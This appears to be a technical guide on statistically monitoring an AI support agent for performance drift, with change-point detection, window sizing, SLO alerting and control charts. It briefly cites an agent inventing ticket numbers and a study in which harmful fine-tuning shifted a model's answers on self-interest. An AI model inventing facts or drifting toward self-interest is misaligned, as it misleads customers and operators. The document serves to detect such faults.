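Software companies have dealt with this problem for years when they rerun speed tests on changing code, because the timings vary even when the code stays the same. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when MongoDB, a database company, replaced a fixed percentage threshold with a change-point detector.

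The old system compared each result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and a run of the last stable release. It opened a ticket if the result differed from any of these by more than a set percentage, 10% by default. Over five months it opened 2,393 tickets. After staff sorted them and linked related ones, 24 tickets, about 1%, described a useful finding. Several tickets could stem from the same real change, so Daly and colleagues put the false alarm share at "up to 99%".

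Most tests varied by less than 10% from run to run, but some varied by 20% or more. One test had a clear change that was smaller than another test's ordinary noise, so no single percentage threshold could catch it without constantly flagging the noisier test. Staff set separate thresholds for different tests, which helped, but the system still produced many false alarms and missed small slowdowns.

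The replacement looks back over a test's history for the point where the results before and after differ most. It then checks whether randomly shuffling the results would often produce an equally large difference. In a trial, it found every slowdown the company was already tracking. Daly and colleagues also examined ten reported changes that matched no existing ticket. Two were real, four were noise and four were unclear, so they estimated a false alarm rate of 40% to 80%. This estimate can't be compared directly with the earlier 99%, because it is based on ten cases and leaves out changes that matched a known problem.

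The more informative results come from three months of regular use in 2019, when the new system flagged 178 versions of the code, and 126 of them (71%) matched a ticket. One person could check the new system's alarms with time to spare, whereas previously one person could not keep up.

However, MongoDB changed more than the statistics. The new system grouped 12,321 change points by code version, so staff had only 178 items to review. It also compared whole stretches of results, while the old rule compared single noisy runs. A percentage threshold applied to averages of several runs would probably have done better than the one MongoDB abandoned.

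The new method was also slow. It needed at least three results after a change before it could report the change, and alerts typically arrived five or six days after the programmer's edit. Daly and colleagues suggested adding a separate check for extreme single results so that staff would hear about very large slowdowns immediately.

### Mozilla's two-part rule

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, already used a two-part rule when researchers compared it with the alternatives. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, explain how it works. For each version of the code, the system compares 12 to 24 earlier measurements with 12 later ones and computes

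$$t = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{standard error of that difference}}$$

It raises an alert if $t$ is above 7 and the averages differ by more than 2%. If the measurements were independent and normally distributed, chance would produce a $t$ above 7 less than once in a million comparisons.

Real measurements don't reliably meet either condition. From May 2023 to May 2024, Mozilla's staff marked 12.5% of 3,912 groups of alerts as false and 56.3% as real, with the other 31.2% still undecided. If the undecided groups split in the same proportions, about 18% of all groups were false. One false alert took an engineer about four working days to investigate.

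To measure what the rule missed, Besbes and colleagues had eleven Mozilla engineers mark the changes in 174 series of test results. They then ran 25 detection methods, alone and in combination, on the same series. They measured precision, the share of reported changes that an engineer had marked, and recall, the share of marked changes that the method found. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, so a method scores well only if both are high.

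| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's rule | 99% | 58% | 71% |
| Similar two-part rule with a lenient test | 34% | 89% | 45% |
| MongoDB's method, tuned | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Best method that works result by result, tuned | 73% | 68% | 67% |
| CUSUM, tuned | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| Agreement of at least three out of four methods | 86% | 75% | 78% |
| No alarms at all | 100% | 27% | 41% |

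The best approach combined four methods that analyze a whole series after the fact, and raised an alarm when at least three agreed. Its F1 score was 7.8 points higher than that of Mozilla's rule. It found many more of the changes but also raised more false alarms. The best single method, MongoDB's, scored 3.4 points higher than Mozilla's rule.

The second row keeps Mozilla's default windows and 2% minimum but uses a closely related t-test and accepts results that chance would produce up to 5% of the time. Precision falls from 99% to 34%, while recall rises from 58% to 89%. The strictness of the significance condition mattered far more than the choice between Mozilla's method and MongoDB's.

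The last row shows that every method's score is inflated. To avoid dividing by zero, Besbes and colleagues counted the first point of each series as a change that every method had found, so a method that never raises an alarm gets an F1 of 41%. The 99% precision of Mozilla's rule is also inflated, because the series came from the company's two most reliable sets of tests and a detection counted as correct if even one engineer had marked a change nearby. The researchers tuned the other methods on the same 174 series used for scoring, but left Mozilla's rule as it was. Even with its default settings, MongoDB's method beat Mozilla's by 2.8 points.

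Of twelve Mozilla engineers surveyed about the results, eleven wanted the company to prioritize reducing missed slowdowns, while the twelve were evenly split on prioritizing fewer false alarms. None chose a single method for everyday use, and most preferred a vote among methods. Mozilla has begun to install a voting system.

### A different winner in October 2026

*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using test results from MongoDB, SAP's HANA database and Oracle's multi-language runtime GraalVM. Fourteen people with experience in performance engineering marked suspected changes, and 1,154 series received marks from five people each. The researchers then tested 12 methods.

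Binary segmentation ranked first overall of the 12 methods, both with its default settings and after tuning. It splits a series at the point that best separates it into two levels, then repeats the search in each part. MongoDB's method also did well, with an F1 of 0.86 by default. The average across all 12 methods was 0.70 by default and 0.90 with the best possible settings for each series. An operator could not reach 0.90 in practice, because choosing those settings requires knowing the right answers in advance.

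In the Mozilla study, binary segmentation had done slightly worse than Mozilla's existing rule, even after tuning, so the best method differed between collections of speed tests. Results also varied within the October study, where the average default score was 0.84 on GraalVM's steady series and 0.65 on SAP's.

### From speed tests to agents

Neither comparison included a plain percentage threshold, so they don't show how much better a change-point detector is than one. The practical evidence against fixed percentages comes mainly from MongoDB's experience. The arithmetic still applies to agents, since a pass rate based on 50 sessions is noisier than most of MongoDB's tests. A healthy support agent's score varies by about 14% of its average in either direction.

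The rankings are a weaker guide. Most of the successful methods worked in hindsight, using results from after each change. At Mozilla, none of the methods that process results one by one beat the existing rule. CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations, scored lower than a method that never raises an alarm, although Besbes and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of such methods to their settings. Both studies also accepted detections up to five results early or late, which for the support agent would be five windows, or 40 hours.

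Speed tests also have the advantage that engineers can repeat them, while an operator can't rerun yesterday's customer sessions. When Mozilla's system detects a possible slowdown, it tests the versions of the code in between, several times each, to find the one responsible.

Copying the settings would also be a mistake. If the operator applied Mozilla's rule to 12 windows before and 12 after a suspected change, with 50 scored sessions in each window, only a drop of about 16 points that lasted four days would set off the alarm. With 500 sessions per window, a 5-point drop would be enough.

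A better detector also can't make up for a poor measurement. One DataStax team received about three false reports a month because its test machines were unstable, and typical response times often rose or fell by 10%. Fleming and colleagues report that the false reports stopped after the team moved its tests to more stable machines. For the support agent, a judge whose grading changes from night to night could cause similar false alarms.

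### When a fixed limit makes sense

A fixed limit is easy to understand and check. Anyone with the scores can work out whether the alarm should have gone off on a given night, which is harder with a vote among four algorithms. Drawing on Google's experience running its own services, *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends simple monitoring and warns against "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds. It makes an exception for rules that detect unexpected changes in the number of user requests, which Google still keeps as simple as possible.

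Fixed limits also work well for large, sudden failures. Arroyo describes a demonstration in which a travel agent's tool-selection accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.30. Almost any threshold would catch a drop that large within one window.

A fixed limit does not move when the agent slowly gets worse. Suppose the support agent's pass rate falls by one point a week. A rule that compares each week with the one before would probably miss the decline every time, because the weekly score has a standard error of 1.2 points. A fixed floor of 70% would be slow, but it would set off the alarm after about ten weeks at the latest.

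A fixed limit suits a contractual or safety requirement. If the shop has promised that the agent will resolve 75% of cases, a score of 73% is a problem whether the agent has drifted or has always been that bad. Because of noise, an agent with a true pass rate of 80% will still score below 75% in 19% of its 50-session windows, so the promise should cover a longer period. Over a month of 4,500 scored sessions, the standard error is only 0.6 points.

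In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, AWS warns against using fixed limits alone, because they catch obvious breakages but can miss gradual changes that add up without crossing a threshold. For example, if the support agent slips from 80% to 75% and stays there, a 72% threshold with 500 sessions per window will set off the alarm in only 7% of windows. AWS recommends recording two to four weeks of normal behavior and using software that learns the usual range and updates it as the agent changes.

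Those updates bring back the risk that the baseline will follow a slow decline, so a fixed floor is still useful for catching drops below the level that customers must get. A comparison with recent behavior can catch smaller changes above that floor.

AWS also advises operators to look for persistent declines instead of reacting to single dips. A simple rule is to raise an alarm only after two bad windows in a row. Besbes and colleagues cite a monitoring system for a large case-management service that used such a rule and caught all four slowdowns in 23 days with no false alarms, though four incidents are too few to show how reliable it is. For the support agent with 50 sessions per window, requiring two consecutive scores of 72% or lower would reduce false alarms from one every three days to one every 30 days. If the true pass rate fell to 72%, the average detection delay would rise from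 14 hours to 41 hours.

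## How long must the window be?

The support agent's eight-hour window holds 50 scored sessions, too few to show anything but a large drop. A longer window is less noisy, but the operator has to wait for it to fill. How long it needs to be depends mostly on the smallest drop worth acting on.

### Sessions needed for a given drop

Suppose the operator wants to catch a fall in the pass rate from a baseline $p_0$ to a lower level $p_1$. The number of scored sessions this takes is

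$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

The value $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard errors between the baseline and the threshold, and it sets the false alarm rate. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters, so 1.645 gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy windows. The value $z_\beta$ sets the power, the chance of an alarm when the drop is real, and 0.84 gives 80%. The two square roots are the standard deviations of a single session's result before and after the drop.

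For a drop from 80% to 75%, the formula gives a window of about 420 sessions. The threshold then lies 1.645 standard errors below 80%, at 76.8%. The degraded agent's scores center on 75%, which is 0.84 standard errors below the threshold, so 80% of its windows set off the alarm.

| Drop from 80% | Sessions, if the baseline is exact | Time at 150 a day | Sessions, if the baseline has equally many | Time at 150 a day |
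|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 1 day | 230 | 2 days |
| 5 points | 420 | 3 days | 860 | 6 days |
| 2 points | 2,530 | 17 days | 5,130 | 34 days |
| 1 point | 10,020 | 67 days | 20,150 | 134 days |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed. Requiring a lower false alarm rate or higher power increases the number less. For the 5-point drop, the window would need about 670 sessions for a 1% false alarm rate, or about 590 for 90% power.

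Grading more sessions is the quickest way to shorten the wait. If the judge graded all 1,500 daily sessions, it would reach 420 in under seven hours and 2,530 in under two days.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, starts with a given test and calculates the smallest change it can detect. For a test that looks for changes in either direction, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, that change is 2.8 standard errors. For 95% power, the change must be 1.29 times as large.

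### A noisy baseline

The first two columns of figures apply only if the operator knows the normal pass rate exactly. If the 80% is estimated from earlier sessions, it has a standard error too. When both samples are the same size, the difference between their pass rates has about twice the variance of a single pass rate, so the operator needs about twice as many sessions in each sample.

A larger baseline helps. If $n_0$ is the number of sessions needed with an exact baseline and $m$ is the number of sessions in the real one, the window needs roughly

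$$n = \frac{1}{1/n_0 - 1/m}$$

With a month of 4,500 scored sessions as the baseline, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 460 sessions, hardly more than before. Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 5,800 sessions, or 39 days. With a baseline of only 2,000 sessions, no window is long enough to detect a 2-point drop this reliably, because the uncertainty in the baseline alone is too large.

Published model comparisons are subject to the same limit. *evalci* reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

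### Sudden falls in a long window

After a sudden drop in performance, a rolling window still includes sessions from before the drop. If the support agent's true pass rate falls from 80% to 60%, a 17-day average is still 78.8% a day later.

The next table shows how long the expected average takes to reach a threshold 2.3 standard errors below the baseline. The actual alarm can come earlier or later by chance.

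| Window and threshold | Fall to 60% | Fall to 70% | Fall to 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (50 sessions), 67% | 5 hours | never | never |
| 3 days (450 sessions), 75.7% | 16 hours | 31 hours | never |
| 17 days (2,550 sessions), 78.2% | 37 hours | 3 days | 10 days |

No window is best for all three falls in score. The eight-hour window detects the large one fastest, but only the 17-day window reliably detects the smallest.

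These delays also depend on the operator tightening the threshold as the window grows. An operator who moved to a 17-day window but kept the old 72% threshold would wait almost a week for an alarm after a fall to 60%. By then, about 2,000 more customers than usual would have had a failed session.

The average over a long window is also slow to recover. If the operator repairs the agent after two days at 60%, the 17-day average stays below 78.2% for about 15 more days. A second fault in that time could go unnoticed because the alarm is already on.

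### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

These limits apply to MarginLab's public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every day MarginLab runs the agent on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, and it also reports weekly and monthly averages. According to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab is not affiliated with model suppliers and always tests the latest release of Claude Code.

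*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives thresholds for statistical significance of 13.8 points for a day (50 runs), 4.8 for a week (350 runs) and 2.3 for a month (1,400 runs). The tracker would miss a real drop exactly as large as the threshold about half the time. At a pass rate near 58%, Kaplan's multiple of 2.8 standard errors is about 20 points for a day, 7 for a week and 4 for a month.

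In late January 2026, when Claude Code ran on the earlier model Opus 4.5, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. The site frontpage reproduces a discussion of the result from the programmers' forum Hacker News, where qwesr123 called it a statistically significant drop over the past month. If the baseline is exact, the drop is

$$z = \frac{0.58 - 0.54}{\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 / 655}} \approx 2.1$$

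standard errors. That just passes the usual two-sided limit of 1.96. If the baseline also rests on 655 runs, $z$ falls to about 1.5, and an unchanged agent would show a gap this large about 14% of the time.

The verdict therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and MarginLab appears to treat its baseline as exact. At a pass rate near 58%, 1,400 runs give a threshold of 2.6 points if the baseline is exact and 3.7 points if it is estimated from another 1,400 runs. MarginLab's figure of 2.3 does not allow for noise in the baseline. One participant in the discussion objected to the method for this reason.

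*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes the tasks as a fixed subset. If the same 50 come back every day, the simple formula overstates the noise, which strengthens MarginLab's case. If half the variance comes from differences in task difficulty, $z$ is about 2.1 even with an equally large baseline. But all runs on one day share the same software version and similar server conditions, so 655 runs may carry less information than 655 independent ones. The January figures are reasonable grounds for suspicion but don't establish a month-long decline.

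A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in the discussion that a fault had entered the harness, the software around the model, on January 26 and that Anthropic had rolled it back on January 28. This fault probably doesn't explain the monthly figure. A shortfall of 4 points over 655 runs is about 26 extra failures. To cause all of them in three days, at 50 runs a day, the fault would have had to cut the pass rate by about 17 points.

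A fault this short is hard for the tracker to catch. Unless the fault is severe, its effect stays within the daily threshold of about 14 points, and the monthly average dilutes it.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark family these tasks come from, suggested in the same discussion that MarginLab run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab put the cost of its 50 daily runs at $100 to $150 at Anthropic's standard prices, so the larger schedule would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

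### Short and long windows together

Operators of ordinary online services deal with sudden and slow failures by using several windows at once. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains a widely applicable version. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the share of requests that may fail, here 0.1%. The burn rate is the actual error rate divided by the allowed one. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

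Google recommends calling an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in one hour. Two percent of 30 days is 14.4 hours, so this is a burn rate of 14.4, or an error rate of 1.44%. The same calculation gives the other settings.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer |
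| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket |

The alarm goes off only if the error rate is too high in both a long window and a short one. The long window shows that the problem is significant, and the short one shows that it is still happening. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The one-hour average crosses the limit after about five minutes and stays above it for an hour after the errors stop. The five-minute average drops back below the limit within five minutes of the errors stopping, which ends the alarm.

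Google advises against the simpler rule of raising an alarm only after a score has stayed bad for a set time, because a single good reading restarts the timer. A service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never set off an alarm that required ten bad minutes in a row. The support agent's rule of two bad eight-hour windows in a row can miss intermittent faults for the same reason.

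Google's burn rates don't work for the support agent. If the shop promises a 75% pass rate, the budget is 25%. A healthy agent with 20% failures has a burn rate of 0.8, and an agent that fails every session reaches only 4, so alarms set at 14.4 and 6 could never go off. Google points out a similar problem with a 90% target, where a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour.

Pairing a long window with a short one does carry over, with thresholds based on the noise. Suppose the operator adds a one-day condition to the 17-day alarm, so that both averages must be below 78.2% for the alarm to sound. If the agent spends two days at 60% and the operator then repairs it, the one-day average should recover within a day, and the alarm should stop about two weeks earlier than with the long window alone.

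But with 150 scored sessions a day, a healthy agent scores below 78.2% on about three days in ten, so the alarm would keep coming back until the bad days had left the long window. Grading all 1,500 sessions a day after a repair would reduce the frequency of these low scores to about one day in 25. Google's short windows work well because a busy service handles many requests in five minutes.

The operator could then use the eight-hour threshold of 67% to call someone at once, and the paired 17-day alarm to open a ticket for the next working day, though each added rule brings its own false alarms. Google Cloud similarly recommends a long lookback period for slow problems, with a threshold only slightly worse than the ideal level.

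For services with little traffic, Google suggests generating artificial requests or combining related services. An agent's operator can run test tasks at quiet times, though successful tests may hide a fault that affects only real customers. Combining the scores of several small agents that use the same model could reveal a problem with that model sooner, but it would also dilute the effect of a fault confined to one agent.

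### More information from the same number of runs

With a fixed test set, the operator can compare the agent's results on the same tasks before and after a suspected change. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two periods and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. If the tasks that were hard last week are still hard, $\rho$ is positive and the difference is less noisy. Suppose half the variance in the support agent's test results comes from differences between tasks. Then $\rho$ is 0.5, and catching a 5-point drop takes about 430 tasks on each side instead of 860.

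Repeating each task also helps, up to a point. Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to detect, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ replaces $z_\alpha$ because the test is two-sided. $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts at each task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between attempts at the same task. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true change differs from task to task.

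More attempts per task shrink the $\sigma^2$ terms but do not change $\omega^2$. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5, and with unlimited attempts it would still be 6.6. If a fault makes every task slightly harder, running 110 tasks four times is about as good as running 430 once. If it breaks only one kind of task, the result depends on how many tasks of that kind are in the set, so a wider range of tasks is more useful than more attempts.

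Kaplan measured how small a change this kind of comparison can detect, using two small open models and 30 questions about the model's self-interest, each in six wordings. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it about 85% or 63% of the time. An LLM judge classified the answers, but its inconsistency caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would help more than making the judge more consistent.

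Kaplan's results also show that a large sample can't make up for the wrong test conditions. After training on data in which 75% of the medical answers were subtly harmful, one model's score on the self-interest questions fell by about 1 point when it reasoned before answering and by 30 points when it didn't. An operator who tests with reasoning on but serves customers with it off could miss nearly all of such a drop.

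Live sessions happen only once, so the operator can't pair them. The nearest substitute is stratified sampling, in which the operator sorts sessions by type before grading, samples each type separately and combines the results in fixed proportions. With the pass rates used earlier, 90% for routine questions and 60% for disputes, grading 100 routine sessions and 50 disputes each day lowers the variance by 12.5%. Detecting a 5-point drop then takes about 370 sessions instead of about 420.

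The larger benefit is that the score no longer falls just because there are more disputes one night. This requires the operator to recognize each type reliably and keep the proportions fixed even when the real mix changes.

### Rare misbehavior

A behavior that occurs once in a thousand sessions, such as inventing a ticket number, often doesn't appear in the sample at all, and the operator wants to know how reassuring its absence is.

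If the true rate is $p$ and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

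If a day's 150 scored sessions contain no invented ticket numbers, the support agent could still be inventing them in up to 2% of sessions. After a month with none in 4,500 scored sessions, the limit is one in 1,500, or 30 of the 45,000 sessions the agent handles each month.

The operator can detect a rise by setting a threshold on the count. Suppose a fault raises the rate from its normal one in 1,000 sessions to one in 100. Over three days, or 450 scored sessions, the expected number of cases goes from 0.45 to 4.5. An alarm at three or more cases would go off falsely in about 1% of three-day windows and would catch the rise 83% of the time.

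These calculations assume that the judge recognizes every case. If it catches only one in five, a sample with no reported cases limits the rate to $15/n$ instead of $3/n$, and a month with no reported cases is compatible with a true rate of one case in every 300 sessions. The judge may also flag good sessions. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it would report four or five cases every three days even if the agent never invented anything, so someone has to read the flagged sessions before the operator counts them.

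## How do change-point detectors add up small signs of change?

Suppose the support agent passes 36 of 50 sessions one night, 35 the next morning and 37 that afternoon. None of these scores is unusual by itself, but a healthy agent would pass 108 or fewer of 150 sessions only about 1% of the time. An alarm that tests each window separately misses this pattern. Change-point detectors carry evidence over from one window to the next, so several slightly low scores can together set off an alarm.

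The classical methods come from factories, where engineers plotted measurements on charts to see when a machine needed adjusting.

### Shewhart's limits on single windows

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924. In its usual form, it raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from its normal level:

$$|x_t - p_0| > 3\sigma$$

Here $x_t$ is the score in window $t$, $p_0$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ is the score's usual spread, which for the support agent is the standard error of 5.7 points. The lower limit is 63%, so a window with 31 passes or fewer sets off the alarm. The only setting to choose is the multiplier, which is 3 here.

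If windows are independent, the average number of windows until an alarm, called the average run length, is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in one window. A normally distributed score is more than three standard deviations from its average 0.27% of the time, which gives one false alarm every 370 windows, or 123 days, on average. If the true pass rate falls by 5.7 points, or one standard deviation, the lower limit is still two standard deviations below the new level. Only 2.3% of windows fall below that limit, so the alarm takes 44 windows on average, or 15 days.

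Operators can add alarm rules for patterns, such as seven scores in a row on the same side of the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises against this for routine monitoring, because the extra rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

### Page's cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far scores fall short of the baseline. For an alarm on drops, the total after window $t$ is

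$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + (p_0 - x_t) - K)$$

and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $H$. The allowance $K$ comes off the total in every window, so the ordinary ups and downs of a healthy agent don't accumulate. It is usually half the size of the drop that the operator wants to catch quickly. $H$ then sets the false alarm rate. Both are usually multiples of the spread, $K = k\sigma$ and $H = h\sigma$, and a common choice is $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

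The total never goes below zero. Without that floor, a good month would build up credit that could hide a later decline.

The arithmetic is easiest in failures per window. The support agent normally has 10 failures per window, with a standard error of 2.83, so $K$ is 1.4 failures and $H$ is 14.1. After each window, the operator adds that window's failures to a running total and subtracts 11.4, which is the normal 10 plus $K$. In this invented example, the true pass rate falls from 80% to 70% at the start of window 5.

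| Window | True pass rate | Failures out of 50 | Failures minus 11.4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 13 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 80% | 10 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | 14 | +2.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 70% | 16 | +4.6 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 70% | 12 | +0.6 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 70% | 17 | +5.6 | 13.4 |
| 9 | 70% | 15 | +3.6 | 17.0 (alarm) |
| 10 | 70% | 16 | +4.6 | 21.6 |

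The alarm goes off at the end of window 9, 40 hours after the drop began. No window comes near the 19 failures that Shewhart's limit requires. A limit of 15 failures would have caught the drop in window 6, but would also give a false alarm every 11 days.

The CUSUM also gives estimates of when the change began and how large it was. The total was last at zero after window 4, so the decline probably began in window 5. The total has risen by 17.0 over the five windows since window 4, so failures have averaged 11.4 + 17.0/5 = 14.8 per window, a pass rate of 70.4%.

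Machine learning researchers often use the same rule under the name Page-Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two are mathematically equivalent. The Page-Hinkley version lets the total go below zero and measures how far it has risen from its lowest point so far. Quality engineers usually fix the baseline $p_0$ in advance, while drift detection software usually uses the average of all scores to date, so a decline gradually lowers the baseline.

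### Exponentially weighted averages

S. W. Roberts described the third chart in 1959. The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new score with the previous average:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

The average starts at the baseline, and the alarm goes off when it falls below

$$p_0 - L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

$\lambda$ is the weight of the newest score. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the newest score counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule is the same as Shewhart's. Averaging shrinks the noise by the square-root factor, and $L$ sets the false alarm rate.

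For the support agent, $\lambda = 0.2$ shrinks the standard error from 5.7 points to 1.9. With $L = 2.938$, the limit is 74.5%. In the ten windows above, the EWMA falls to 76.5% after window 6 and to 74.3% after window 8, so it raises an alarm one window before the CUSUM does. On other data, the CUSUM could easily raise an alarm first.

In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) calculated which $\lambda$ detects a change of a given size fastest. With one false alarm every 500 observations, the best $\lambda$ is 0.05 for a change of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation, and about 0.37 for two.

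An EWMA can be slow to detect a drop if the agent's recent scores were high by chance, because the new low scores first have to bring the average back down. In Lucas and Saccucci's worst case, this raises the average delay for a one-standard-deviation change from about 10 observations to 13. They still found little practical difference between the EWMA and the CUSUM, and recommended that organizations already using one of them keep using it.

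An EWMA can also work when only selected cases are graded. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) use some of a limited number of checks on cases similar to recent large errors and the rest on areas that nobody has checked lately. They tested the method on simulated data and electricity prices. A support agent's operator could similarly grade more disputes after a bad night, but couldn't then compare the raw pass rate with the usual 80%, because disputes fail more often.

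### Forty-four windows or ten

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for all three charts. The table converts them to the support agent's eight-hour windows, with days in brackets. The charts detect changes in either direction, and the figures assume independent, normally distributed scores and a baseline that is known exactly.

| True drop | Shewhart, 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
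|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 (123) | 465 (155) | 465 (155) | 370 (123) |
| 2.8 points | 155 (52) | 38 (13) | 40 (13) | 58 (19) |
| 5.7 points | 44 (15) | 10.4 (3.5) | 10.4 (3.5) | 12.7 (4.2) |
| 11.3 points | 6.3 (2.1) | 4.0 (1.3) | 3.7 (1.2) | 3.4 (1.1) |
| 17 points | 2.0 (0.7) | 2.6 (0.9) | 2.4 (0.8) | 2.0 (0.7) |

The CUSUM detects a drop of one standard error in three and a half days, while Shewhart's limit takes more than two weeks and gives more false alarms. When Lucas and Saccucci set Shewhart's chart and an EWMA to the same rate of one false alarm per 500 observations, Shewhart's chart took 55 observations to detect a drop of this size and the EWMA took 11. Shewhart's limit detects very large drops slightly faster than the CUSUM.

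The CUSUM figures are easy to check with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For a chart that looks only for drops,

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

where $\Delta$ is the true drop in standard errors minus $k$. A drop of one standard error gives $\Delta = 0.5$ and an average delay of 10.3 windows. With no drop, $\Delta = -0.5$ and the average run length is 938 windows.

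That second figure is about twice the 465 in the table because an alarm on drops ignores improvements. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) explains that an equation links the two kinds of run length. The false alarm rates of the two directions add up:

$$\frac{1}{\text{ARL}_{\text{both}}} = \frac{1}{\text{ARL}_{\text{up}}} + \frac{1}{\text{ARL}_{\text{down}}}$$

An operator who wants alarms only for declines therefore gets a false alarm from this CUSUM every 931 windows, or ten months, with the same delay. That is infrequent enough that the operator could lower the limit to $h = 4$, which shortens the delay to 8.4 windows but brings a false alarm every 16 weeks.

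Unusually high failure counts are more common than a normal curve predicts. On the support agent's actual counts, Shewhart's limit gives a false alarm every 400 windows and takes 27 windows to catch the 5.7-point drop. The CUSUM gives a false alarm roughly every 650 windows and still catches the drop in about 10. The CUSUM's advantage is smaller than in the textbook but still large.

The two kinds of rule work well together. Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding a Shewhart limit of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations to an EWMA to catch sudden large changes with few extra false alarms. At four standard errors, the support agent's limit would be 57%, or 28 passes. The added limit also makes the alarm sensitive to a single outlying window. Where such windows are common, Lucas and Saccucci suggest leaving an extreme score out of the average and raising an alarm only if a second one follows immediately.

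After a repair, the operator may want a more sensitive alarm in case the repair didn't work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, starting the CUSUM at half its limit instead of zero shortens the average delay from 10.4 windows to 6.35 when the score drops by one standard error. The time to a false alarm falls by only 7.5%.

### Scoring one session at a time

A CUSUM doesn't need windows. The operator can update it after every graded session by adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the result fits a degraded agent than a healthy one. If $f_0$ is the normal failure rate and $f_1$ the rate after the drop, the steps are

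$$\text{failure: } \ln\frac{f_1}{f_0}, \qquad \text{pass: } \ln\frac{1-f_1}{1-f_0}$$

To detect a rise in failures from 20% to 30%, this version adds 0.405 for each failure and subtracts 0.134 for each pass, again never going below zero. With a limit of about 6.5, it has roughly the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM in the ten-window example. It catches a fall in the pass rate to 70% after about 205 sessions, or 33 hours, on average, compared with about 38 hours for the window version. The gain is modest because the window version already combines evidence. The main advantage of updating after each session is that a sudden collapse can set off the alarm before the window is full.

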